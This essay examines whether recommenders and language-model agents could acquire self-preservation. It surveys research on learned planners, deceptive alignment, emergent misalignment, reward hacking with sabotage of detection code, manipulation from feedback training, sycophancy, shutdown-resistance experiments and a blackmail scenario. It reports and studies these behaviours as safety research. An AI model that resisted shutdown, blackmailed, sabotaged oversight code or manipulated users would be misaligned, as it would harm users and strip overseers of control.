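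A feed might be disruptive to replace for ordinary reasons. Other teams' software may depend on its outputs, or video makers may have built their businesses around what it promotes. It may also have shifted its users' tastes towards what it recommends, so a new version could do worse with those users at first and lose a test against the old one. People will also defend a feed that makes a lot of money.

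**Selection for persistence** can look like self-preservation from the outside. Brambles are common in gardens partly because their roots make them hard to pull up, but a bramble has no representation of the gardener. A recommendation feed can similarly last because it is hard to remove, without having any representation of the people who might remove it.

Selection could in principle produce more specific protection against replacement. If some versions happened to rank news about their own replacement lower, and this made them last longer, an outer loop would favour them without any planning. But versions would have to differ in how they rank such news, and the difference would have to survive retraining and affect the company's decisions. With few tests and such a tiny effect, selection would be very weak.

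The best-known general argument of this kind is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023). Hendrycks argues that evolution requires only variation, a way of passing on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread, so it can happen outside biology. AI systems can meet all three requirements, and this is, in effect, his answer to LeCun and Zador's point that AI systems did not evolve. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that deceive people, gain power and put their own spread first.

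In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich object that this kind of selection is more like domestication than natural selection. People choose which AI systems to copy and can choose obedient ones, much as breeders chose docile dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be dangerous.

The comparison with domestication fits recommenders well. A feed can't copy itself, and engineers decide what goes into the next version. They also have a reason to avoid feeds that are hard to replace, because these slow down their work. But breeders can only select for traits they notice, and a company that chooses between feeds on watch time isn't selecting for obedience or for leaving users' tastes alone. The comparison is therefore a good reason to doubt that selection will give feeds a survival instinct, but a weaker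 reason to doubt that it will favour feeds that change people.

### When training might produce a planner

Selection can work on systems that don't plan. A separate worry is that training might produce planning inside a model even though nobody programmed it to plan.

Training can produce a model that searches over possible actions to reach a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call such a model a mesa-optimiser. A simpler name is a **learned planner**. Its goal could differ from the training objective. Suppose engineers train a program to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training, and nothing else, is red. A planner that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would behave identically in training but differently in a maze with blue doors.

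They argue that varied tasks make a learned planner more likely, and they illustrate this with a simple formula. Training has a fixed amount *P* of what they call optimisation power, which is roughly how far it can narrow down the possible behaviours. It can spend all of it on ready-made rules for *N* different situations. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) of it on building a planner that does an amount *x* of searching in whatever situation comes up. The total amount of optimisation behind each situation is then

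(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* = 1,000, *x* = 10 and *f*(*x*) = 200. With rules alone, the full 1,000 is divided among the situations. Including the planner leaves 800 to divide but adds 10 in every situation. With ten situations, rules alone give each one 100, and including the planner gives 80 + 10 = 90. With 100 situations, rules alone give 10, and including the planner gives 8 + 10 = 18. Including the planner is better once there are more than 20 situations, because it adds the same amount to each one however many there are, while the share from rules shrinks.

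Several other things could favour a planner. Training tends to find compact solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. Memory helps because it lets a model continue a calculation over several steps. Modelling people may help too, since a model that can predict people's plans may have some of the machinery needed to make its own.

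A narrow range of tasks also makes a planner less likely, as does a penalty on computing time, which favours ready-made rules. Engineers can reduce the need for a learned search program by supplying one themselves. Training improves a model in small steps, so it may not produce a planner if a partial one is no use. Hubinger and colleagues present all of this as theory, and said in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous learned planners.

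### What researchers have found inside game-playing networks

Since then, researchers have found good evidence of planning inside networks that play games. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. On its own, the network processes a position once and suggests a move.

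Researchers tested a chess network on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network could not. A simple classifier could use the network's internal activity to identify the player's best next move after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the activity at the square where that later move would land, the probability of choosing the correct first move fell by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Interfering with most other squares had much less effect. So the network uses its representation of the later move to choose the present one.

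This evidence concerned one line of play in difficult puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended it to positions up to seven moves ahead and to alternative lines, and found that the look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

A study of the puzzle game Sokoban provides stronger evidence, because the whole planning process is easier to follow. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a search program. They counted its behaviour as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

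The researchers found all three. The network's internal activity contained routes for the boxes, which the network extended forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, it started with a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. The researchers could steer the network's actions by altering these plans.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the mechanism in a similar network. The researchers identified 59 internal channels that store the plan. Repeatedly erasing the information these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Editing the stored routes changed the network's next move as intended in 88.1% of cases.

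Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned planners with goals of their own exist, and that this network is one. Its internal values differ slightly from its training reward. Training deducted 0.1 for every step, but the stored plans do not record a route's length. The network usually takes short routes anyway, because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it is an example of training producing a network that behaves as intended without containing the exact objective.

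However, a planner inside a network doesn't always determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) re-examined Leela and found thousands of puzzles in which the middle layers ranked the correct move first but the network output a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but later layers overrode it, usually replacing a bold sacrifice with a quieter move.

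Reducing the network's preference for safe play recovered 71.7% of these puzzles. To check whether the training objective caused the override, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search program that produces Leela's training targets. It gave the correct move 93.1% of its weight on average. Training therefore produced the override even though it conflicts with the training objective in these positions. We can't infer what a network will do just by finding a planner in it, or infer its goals just by reading its training objective.

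These results remove one doubt about learned planners by showing that ordinary training can produce them. But the results all come from games that reward thinking ahead unusually strongly, and the plans concern chess pieces and boxes. A Sokoban network, like a chess program with a built-in search, has no representation of anyone switching it off.

### From a learned planner to a hidden goal

The most worrying possibility Hubinger and colleagues describe is *deceptive alignment*. A learned planner with the wrong goal might work out that it is in training and that bad behaviour would lead to it being changed, and so behave well until training was over. This would be self-preservation in the strict sense, since the planner would be acting to avoid being changed, and it could happen even if nobody had rewarded survival.

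The argument that training can produce a goal nobody specified depends on training selecting a model for its outputs without directly checking its goal. If a planner with a bad goal gives the same outputs as one with a good goal, training can't directly tell them apart. This shows that a hidden goal is possible, but not that one is likely.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that systems trained to imitate people are unlikely to develop unspecified goals about the outside world. If a planner did appear inside such a system because it helped with the predictions, it would only need to consider the effects of its choices until the system outputs its prediction. Training never rewards it for modelling what happens to the computer afterwards, so a planner that considers only the calculation it is part of would be simpler and just as useful.

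Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a deceptive planner could protect itself. During training, the useful work would come from the part of the model that predicts what a person would do. The planner would only let that prediction through, which they say a rock could do. Further training would therefore tend to change the planner into something more useful, whatever it did to prevent this.

Much of this applies to click prediction, which also uses supervised training on what people did. But their premise that the planner has never had any visible effect on the outside world is weaker there, because a recommender's logs are full of the effects of earlier recommendations. A planner could in principle learn from these logs that rankings change people. Even so, training would reward it only for using this knowledge to predict clicks, not to influence them.

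The second objection is less certain because it assumes that training can remove a part that does no useful work, but Leela's training left it with a habit that makes it miss checkmates. Cohen and Hutter have a good case that training works against a deceptive planner, but their case doesn't establish how quickly or reliably training would remove one.

### Why click prediction rewards planning weakly

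Some of Hubinger and colleagues' conditions apply to recommenders. A large feed has a huge variety of users and posts, and its main task is to predict what people will do. For example, a model that could work out someone's holiday plan might predict that they will click on a hotel after looking at flights.

But predicting a plan is different from choosing one. The ranker would use the holiday plan to estimate the chance of a click on the hotel, and training would reward it for an accurate estimate, not for finding a series of posts that persuades the user to go on holiday. Even if an ordinary ranker simulated the user's planning well, nothing in it would connect that simulation to a goal of its own. Cohen and Hutter make the same point about imitation. A program that predicts which emails someone would send to buy a computer has not bought one, because somebody still has to send the emails.

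The training labels also differ from those in games. Leela's network learns to match the results of a program that has searched many moves ahead, so every label contains information about the future of the game. In Sokoban, the early pushes determine whether the level can be solved. A click label only records what one user did with one post. Pinterest's scores for later behaviour contain more information about the future, but a supervised model still learns to forecast that behaviour and does not compare ways of bringing it about.

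The need to respond almost instantly also makes planning less likely to develop. A quick rule such as "people who watched three baking videos will probably watch a fourth" is accurate enough to be worth a lot of money. Searching through possible futures would take more computation and would have to improve the predictions enough to justify the delay.

None of this rules out planning in a ranker. Large rankers have many layers, and researchers have examined small game-playing networks much more closely than any commercial feed. But a planner that arose from click prediction would most likely be a tool for predicting clicks, for which a goal beyond the next prediction would be useless. A recommender built on a language model is different, because the model may already be able to plan before it is trained on any clicks.

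## Recommenders built on general-purpose language models

Companies that build recommenders have borrowed network designs and learned parameters from language models, but only the parameters bring general knowledge. The design is usually a **transformer**, which processes a sequence and lets each position draw on the earlier ones. The parameters are the numbers inside the network, which the language model has already learned from text. If a company copies the design but starts from random parameters, the recommender can learn only from the company's own data.

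xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026) describes the ranker for X's feed as "Grok-based", which is easy to misread because Grok is also the name of the company's chatbot. According to the same description, engineers took the transformer code from Grok-1, a language model that xAI released publicly, and adapted it for recommendation. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press report on the release of X's code in January 2026, also describes a borrowed architecture. Neither source establishes that the ranker started from Grok's trained parameters, so the name is no reason to think that the feed has the chatbot's abilities.

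### Transformers trained only on user histories

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes HSTU, a recommender at Meta that processes people's actions much as a language model processes words. A user's history becomes a sequence that alternates between items and responses, such as a video, a like, another video and a skip. To rank a candidate, the model predicts the response that would follow it. The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters and improved the company's metrics by 12.4% in live tests. Despite its size, it modelled only what people do on one company's platform.

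A transformer looks ahead in one sense. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post that its author wrote largly with GPT-4, points out that a transformer's calculations at one position remain available at later ones. Training therefore rewards early calculations for helping with later predictions, and a model may give up a little accuracy on the next item to do better on a later one. But the post also calls this training "consequence-blind", because the model, like any supervised ranker, gets no reward for influencing what the user does later.

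Kuaishou's OneRec goes further than HSTU by replacing the usual series of retrieval and ranking models with a single model. Each video has a three-part code, ordered from coarse to fine, that reflects its content and audience. The model takes a user's history and generates the code of a video to show next. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), OneRec handled about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's two main apps and raised the time people spent in them by 0.54% on one and 1.24% on the other.

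OneRec's engineers also used reinforcement learning, so that the model could outperform the older recommender whose choices were recorded in its logs. For each user in a sample, OneRec generates 512 videos, a separate model predicts how much the user would like each one, and training makes the high-scoring videos more likely. Each video is scored separately, so the training does not optimise long-term reward, as Matveev and colleagues concluded. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Kuaishou's shopping service, where a ranking model provides the reward for a model that proposes products.

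As a side effect of the reinforcement learning, OneRec began to produce many more codes that did not correspond to any video, so the engineers had to add a separate reward for valid codes. This problem could only affect recommendations, because OneRec has no other kind of output.

None of these systems meets any of the five conditions for self-preservation that older recommenders didn't already meet. They predict responses better than older rankers, and OneRec's codes contain some information about what videos show, but their training still concerns the next item. The same is true of X's ranker, unless xAI gave it Grok's parameters.

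### Starting from a pretrained language model

YouTube has put a language model into its recommender. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers took a small model from Google's Gemini 1.5 family and trained it on about 260 billion more tokens. Half the examples came from people's watch histories, and the other half linked each video's code to its title, topics, speech and channel. The engineers then trained the model on logged clicks, using a handwritten reward formula to choose which clicks to include.

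PLUM finds candidate videos, and other models still rank them. In a live test, YouTube compared adding PLUM's candidates with adding the same number from the best existing method. The click-through rate with PLUM was 0.76% higher for long videos and 4.96% higher for short ones.

The engineers also tested how much the language model contributed. They trained four versions and measured how often the video a user watched next was among the first ten suggestions.

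| Starting parameters | Click training only | With extra training on YouTube data first |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Language model | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Starting from a language model added 0.04 without the extra training but only 0.01 with it. Most of the improvement came from YouTube's own data. This weakens the argument that the profits from better recommendations will push YouTube towards ever more general models, although a larger language model might contribute more.

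Kuaishou has tried to use more of a language model's abilities in OneRec-Think, which is built on Alibaba's public model Qwen-8B. It writes out some reasoning about a user's interests before it names a video. *OneRec-Think* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also shows the model switching to relaxing videos when a user asks for them. In a week-long test on 1.29% of traffic, time spent in the app rose by 0.159%. The full model is too slow to answer while someone waits, so it works out the first two parts of a video's code in advance, and a faster version of OneRec adds the last part when the user opens the app.

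The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that Kuaishou's earlier reasoning models had no significant advantage over the same models without reasoning. The company's engineers then taught the model more about what each code means and gave its reasoning a fixed structure. In a ten-day test on part of Kuaishou's advertising for local services, revenue rose by 8.2% when they used the new model both to find adverts and to supply information to the existing recommender.

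Unlike earlier recommenders, these models meet the third condition, because a model trained on general text can represent its own shutdown. It has learned from descriptions of servers, engineers and software updates, and probably from stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. It also comes closer to meeting the fifth condition, because it may be able to work out a plan that never appeared in its click data. Further training could weaken these abilities, but engineers try to preserve them. PLUM could still write ordinary text after its extra training on YouTube data, and OneReason's general test scores stayed close to those of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

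These abilities still do not give a recommender a reason to protect itself. OneReason reasons about a user's interests and which item fits them, and its training does not reward it for staying in use.

### Assistants that also recommend

A chat assistant can recommend things as one of many tasks. *Introducing Shopping Research in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a feature that asks what the user needs, searches the web for several minutes and writes a buyer's guide. The feature can use what ChatGPT has stored from earlier conversations. Amazon announced in November 2025 that its shopping assistant, Rufus, could use a customer's past activity and automatically buy a product once the price fell to a level the customer had set.

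These assistants can do more than reorder a list. They can search the web for new information, ask questions that change what the user reveals, and spend money on purchases. The results of one step affect the next, so an assistant working on a task often meets the first condition for as long as the task lasts. Tools also make the fourth condition easier to meet. An assistant that can only search shops has little influence over its own shutdown, but one that can run commands on the company's computers may have a lot.

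The second condition depends on the task. If Rufus stops running before the price falls, the customer does not get the product unless a replacement carries out the instruction. The same is true of a simple script that checks the price every hour. But an assistant built on a language model may also be able to represent shutdown and plan to avoid it.

| Kind of recommender | Examples | What it adds towards the five conditions |
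|---|---|---|
| Trained only on user and item histories | HSTU, OneRec, probably X's ranker | Nothing new |
| Starts from a language model | PLUM, OneRec-Think | Can represent shutdown; may be able to plan |
| Assistant with memory and tools | ChatGPT's shopping research, Rufus | Tasks with several steps; survival can matter to an unfinished task; more ways to act |

OneRec-Think is close to the boundary between the last two rows, because people can talk to it but it has no tools. The boundaries will probably keep blurring, because OneReason's engineers want to add planning and tool use.

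### How narrow training can change a general model

A language model uses the same parameters to write code, give medical advice and discuss politics, so engineers who adjust them for one task can change its behaviour in others. OneRec's training accident produced meaningless video codes, but an accident in training a language model can affect its answers on almost any subject.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming. Another model graded about 20% of the answers as misaligned. In some, the fine-tuned model recommended that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a user who had only complained of boredom. The original GPT-4o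 gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time.

In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and training on insecure code had almost none if the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as flawed in that version, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change. The two insecure-code versions differed in whether writing the code was a way of harming the user.

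A likely explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and the training made it imitate a worse one. Suppose the model starts with a 99% chance of writing as a helpful character and a 1% chance of writing as a malicious one. The helpful character puts a security flaw in 5% of its programs, and the malicious one in 60%. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of the malicious character over the helpful one by 12, so three examples raise its probability from 1% to about 95%. If the user had asked for the flaw for a class, both characters would supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 1%. Real training adjusts parameters gradually and does not calculate these odds, but the example shows why the reason for the request could matter.

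Later work supports this explanation. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) compared the internal activity of models before and after such training and found a pattern associated with morally bad characters in the original training text. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

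These results are better evidence of a changed character than of a new goal. Betley and colleagues' model usually gave normal answers, and a statement that AI should rule the world does not show that the model was pursuing that outcome. A system with a stable goal would pursue it across different situations, including ones that required several steps.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Anthropic's MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, comes closer to showing that. The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training in which cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also did harmful things that the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12%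 of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks that involved a series of actions.

This is more than a change of tone, since a model needs some idea of what the code is for to sabotage it. The model could still be acting like a character that cheats. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. As with the security class, training on the same actions had a different effect once they no longer suggested bad intentions.

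None of these experiments trained a model to predict clicks, and most click data has no obvious moral meaning. Learning that a user watched one cooking video after another probably wouldn't lead a model to imitate a malicious character. The risk might be greater if training repeatedly rewarded recommendations that were plainly bad for the user, such as gambling adverts for someone trying to stop. Betley and colleagues also trained models on lists of numbers with sinister associations and got some misaligned answers, but mainly when their questions had the same format as the training data. This suggests that harmful training on video codes might have little effect on ordinary conversation, though that may not hold for a model that uses both codes and text.

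A company could check this with little effort by asking its model the same open-ended questions before and after training it on clicks. Tests of general ability would not be enough, because a model can become hostile without getting worse at mathematics.

### Training on approval

A more direct risk is that developers train an assistant to please people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users in four settings, including therapy conversations and help with bookings. Some of the users would reward harmful behaviour. For example, a user with a drug problem might rate a chatbot highly for encouraging him to take more.

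The models learned to do such things even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way. They recognised these users from details in the conversation and manipulated them, while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. This makes the behaviour hard to find. If a tester reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, the chance that none involves a vulnerable user is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Using another model to filter out harmful examples before training helped in some cases, but in others the trained model learned subtler ways to manipulate users.

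This looks more like a learned strategy for getting good ratings from a particular kind of person than a general change of character, which should also have affected the other 98% of users. Like user tampering, the strategy exploits a weakness in the user, but it did not have to change what the user would want later. It also did not require any goal beyond the rating. The weakness was also easy to find because the researchers wrote it into the simulated users.

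A milder version of the problem affected real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update after it scored well and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. This is a clear case of an outer loop favouring behaviour its designers did not want, although the update included several changes and the ratings may not explain all of the flattery.

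*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies language models that compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and simulated audiences chose the ones they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning texts and, in one version, also on the audiences' explanations. The table gives the increases they highlight, compared with the models before this training.

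| Setting | Rise in success | Rise in unwanted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% in sales | 14.0% in deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% in vote share | 22.3% in disinformation, 12.5% in populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% in engagement | 188.6% in disinformation, 16.3% in encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models produced more false content even though they were instructed to stay truthful. On social media, disinformation rose to nearly three times its original rate, alongside a small gain in engagement.

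Some of this is a matter of style, since a model can learn to write populist rhetoric without holding any political view. False claims may also come from a change of style. If audiences prefer vivid posts with exact figures, a model that learns to write such posts may invent the figures. Invented figures mislead readers just as much as deliberate lies, but they don't require the model to have a goal of deceiving anyone. The audiences were also other language models, which may reward different things from real customers and voters.

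These experiments are more worrying than those on insecure code for a company that wants its assistant to recommend products, because such a company would naturally measure ratings, sales and engagement. An assistant optimised for these would probably flatter and exaggerate, and perhaps manipulate a few users, without having a goal of staying in operation.

### Will bounded services turn into agents?

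Companies would have little reason to build systems that meet all five conditions if they could get most of the value of AI from systems that only answer questions or rank items. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition will push companies towards systems that act. A tool gives advice and leaves the action to a person, who is slow and expensive. A company that lets the system act can respond faster and do more, so it will tend to beat a competitor that waits for human approval.

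Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more capable, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on, while a tool has only what people give it. OneRec is a small example. Its engineers let it generate its own recommendations for scoring because the old logs limited what it could learn. This did not require giving it a long-term goal, and a system can explore in this way while remaining a narrow recommender.

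The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the main opposing argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a particular kind of task with limited resources and time. One service might design a part, another test the design, and a third look for faults in the test. Together, they could do everything a general agent could, including developing better services, without any one system having a goal that covers all the work. Drexler argues that people can get very capable AI without making a single agent with open-ended goals, though he does not claim that nobody will build agents. He also argues that an agent can itself be a service if its task has clear limits.

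Feeds have mostly developed as Drexler's argument suggests. YouTube uses a language model to find candidate videos and leaves the ranking to other systems. Kuaishou runs its reasoning models ahead of time and passes their results to a faster recommender. The code page of xAI (now listed there as SpaceXAI) lists the ranking algorithm for X's feed separately from the company's coding agent and the instructions for its Grok assistant. An agent that needed several minutes to plan could not choose posts in half a second, and letting it run commands would not improve its choices.

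OneRec is a partial exception, because it combines steps that used to belong to separate models. The *OneRec Technical Report* puts its operating costs at only 10.6% of those of the older arrangement, which is a strong economic reason to combine them. OneRec does more of the work of recommendation than any one of the models it replaced, but this doesn't make it an agent, because it still picks one video at a time.

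Gwern's argument is stronger for tasks that naturally have many steps. Programmers used to copy a chatbot's suggestions into their own files, but now coding agents edit the files, run the program and correct their own mistakes. Shopping is moving the same way, as Rufus's automatic purchases show. Kuaishou's engineers already have a profitable recommender, and they describe their next aim as an "agentic recommendation foundation model" with planning and tools. This is only a plan, but it supports Gwern's claim that companies will want to turn tools into agents even when the tools work well.

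The products of 2026 therefore support both arguments, in different markets. Delegating a series of actions is very useful in programming and shopping, but of little use in ordering a feed. Neither argument establishes how long an agent's tasks will last or how much it will be able to control. These matter more for self-preservation than whether a company calls its product a service or an agent. A shopping agent with ten minutes and a spending limit has little to gain from continuing to run after the purchase. One that manages a household's spending for years, with access to its own settings, would have more reason to keep running and more ways to do it.

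## How general-purpose agents behave when faced with shutdown

To test how agents built on language models respond to shutdown, researchers have given them a task and told them partway through that a shutdown is coming. Several models have carried on working or tried to prevent the shutdown. How often they do so depends heavily on what their instructions say about shutdown.

### An interrupted maths test

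The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

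Palisade then told the models to comply with a shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that this applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when Palisade gave the instruction priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models. The researchers used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model complied a moment later. The table gives the results, each from about 1,000 runs.

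| Instructions and timing | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Complying has priority over everything else, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the problems are finished | 100% |

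Gemini wrote out its reasoning before acting. Whenever it failed to comply in the second version, it had mentioned finishing its task or at least keeping its progress. The clearer instructions also removed resistance in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

The strict measure counted some attempts to comply as resistance. Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands because it treated this as the way to accept the shutdown, so the researchers added an explanation of how to comply. In their version of the test, their instructions worked better than Palisade's own clarified instructions.

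A perfect score over 1,000 runs also doesn't rule out failure. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that many runs. The researchers acknowledge that the resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a different setting.

### Newer models, and requests they can verify

Those models are now more than a year old. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work. It used 50 tasks or conversations from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done through the command line) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). Testing each model with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording gave 63,000 tests in total.

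An agent may have good reason to doubt a message telling it to stop, because someone could have planted the message in a file to disrupt its work. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature on the request. They counted a response as non-compliant if the model refused, asked to postpone the shutdown, or kept working. Overall, responses were non-compliant in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

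They also ran tests without the signature check. In other tests, they hid an unauthorised shutdown request in the data an agent was reading, and the agent was wrong to stop. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Non-compliant, with signature check | Non-compliant, without it | Stopped by a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
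| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The rate at which a model fails to stop can be misleading on its own. Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped every time when it could verify the request with a signature check, and it was hard to fool with a hidden shutdown request. Without the check, it failed to stop nearly a quarter of the time, which could be mistaken for strong resistance. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely failed to stop, but almost anyone who could put text in front of it could stop it. The signature check came with clear instructions about who the operator was and how to respond, so those may explain some of the improvement.

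Some models verified the signature and still didn't stop, so doubt about the sender can't explain every case. Such cases made up 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench, which works out to about 0.9%, 0.2% and 0.4% of all tests. These figures may slightly overstate resistance, because in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing.

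Thorstad objected that Palisade's results came from a single task and that most failures to comply came from Grok 4 once the instructions were clear. The newer tests partly answer this, since they cover three kinds of work and none of the seven models complied every time. But they also support his view that most models usually stop when the request is clear.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

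Thorstad describes a 2025 Anthropic study of what the company called agentic misalignment, in which Claude 4 had access to fictional company emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude blackmailed the supervisor to get the shutdown cancelled. Models from other companies also did seriously harmful things in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas.

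Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later investigated the cause at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on thousands of examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

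A very different set of examples worked just as well with far less text. In these, the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma. The assistant was not in danger and had no tools, so the training could hardly have taught the model the right answer to the blackmail test. It seems to have changed the model's behaviour more generally.

The Next Web (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence, because Anthropic trained that model and Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the test. In situations less like the test, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models. The later models did not receive this training, so their scores are stronger evidence, although their training text may have included descriptions of the test.

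### Is the agent trying to survive or to finish?

Agents may resist shutdown because staying on is an instrumental goal, as Chin argues in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). Or training on long tasks may have taught them to finish what they start, so they carry on without considering what shutdown would mean. These explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that an agent will resist in the middle of a task and stop willingly afterwards, as Gemini did.

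The newer tests provide some evidence that agents have a simple habit of finishing tasks. On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason in 52.1% of non-compliant responses, said the work was nearly done in 14.4%, and put the task first in 12.0%. Their non-compliance also rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end. When a message warned that the token budget was almost gone and ordered an immediate stop, Kimi replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

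On SWE-chat, non-compliance was highest for a plain request to stop and not continue with the task, which made no mention of terminating the model. Qwen failed to comply with this request 18.2% of the time. Because the request didn't threaten the model's survival, a wish to survive is a poor explanation for ignoring it.

On Terminal-Bench, however, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% early in the recordings to 2.9% near the end, mainly because it described fewer requests as suspicious. Few of the responses that called a request suspicious had used the signature check that would have settled the question. So even within one set of tests, models fail to stop for different reasons, and the reasons they give may not be the real ones.

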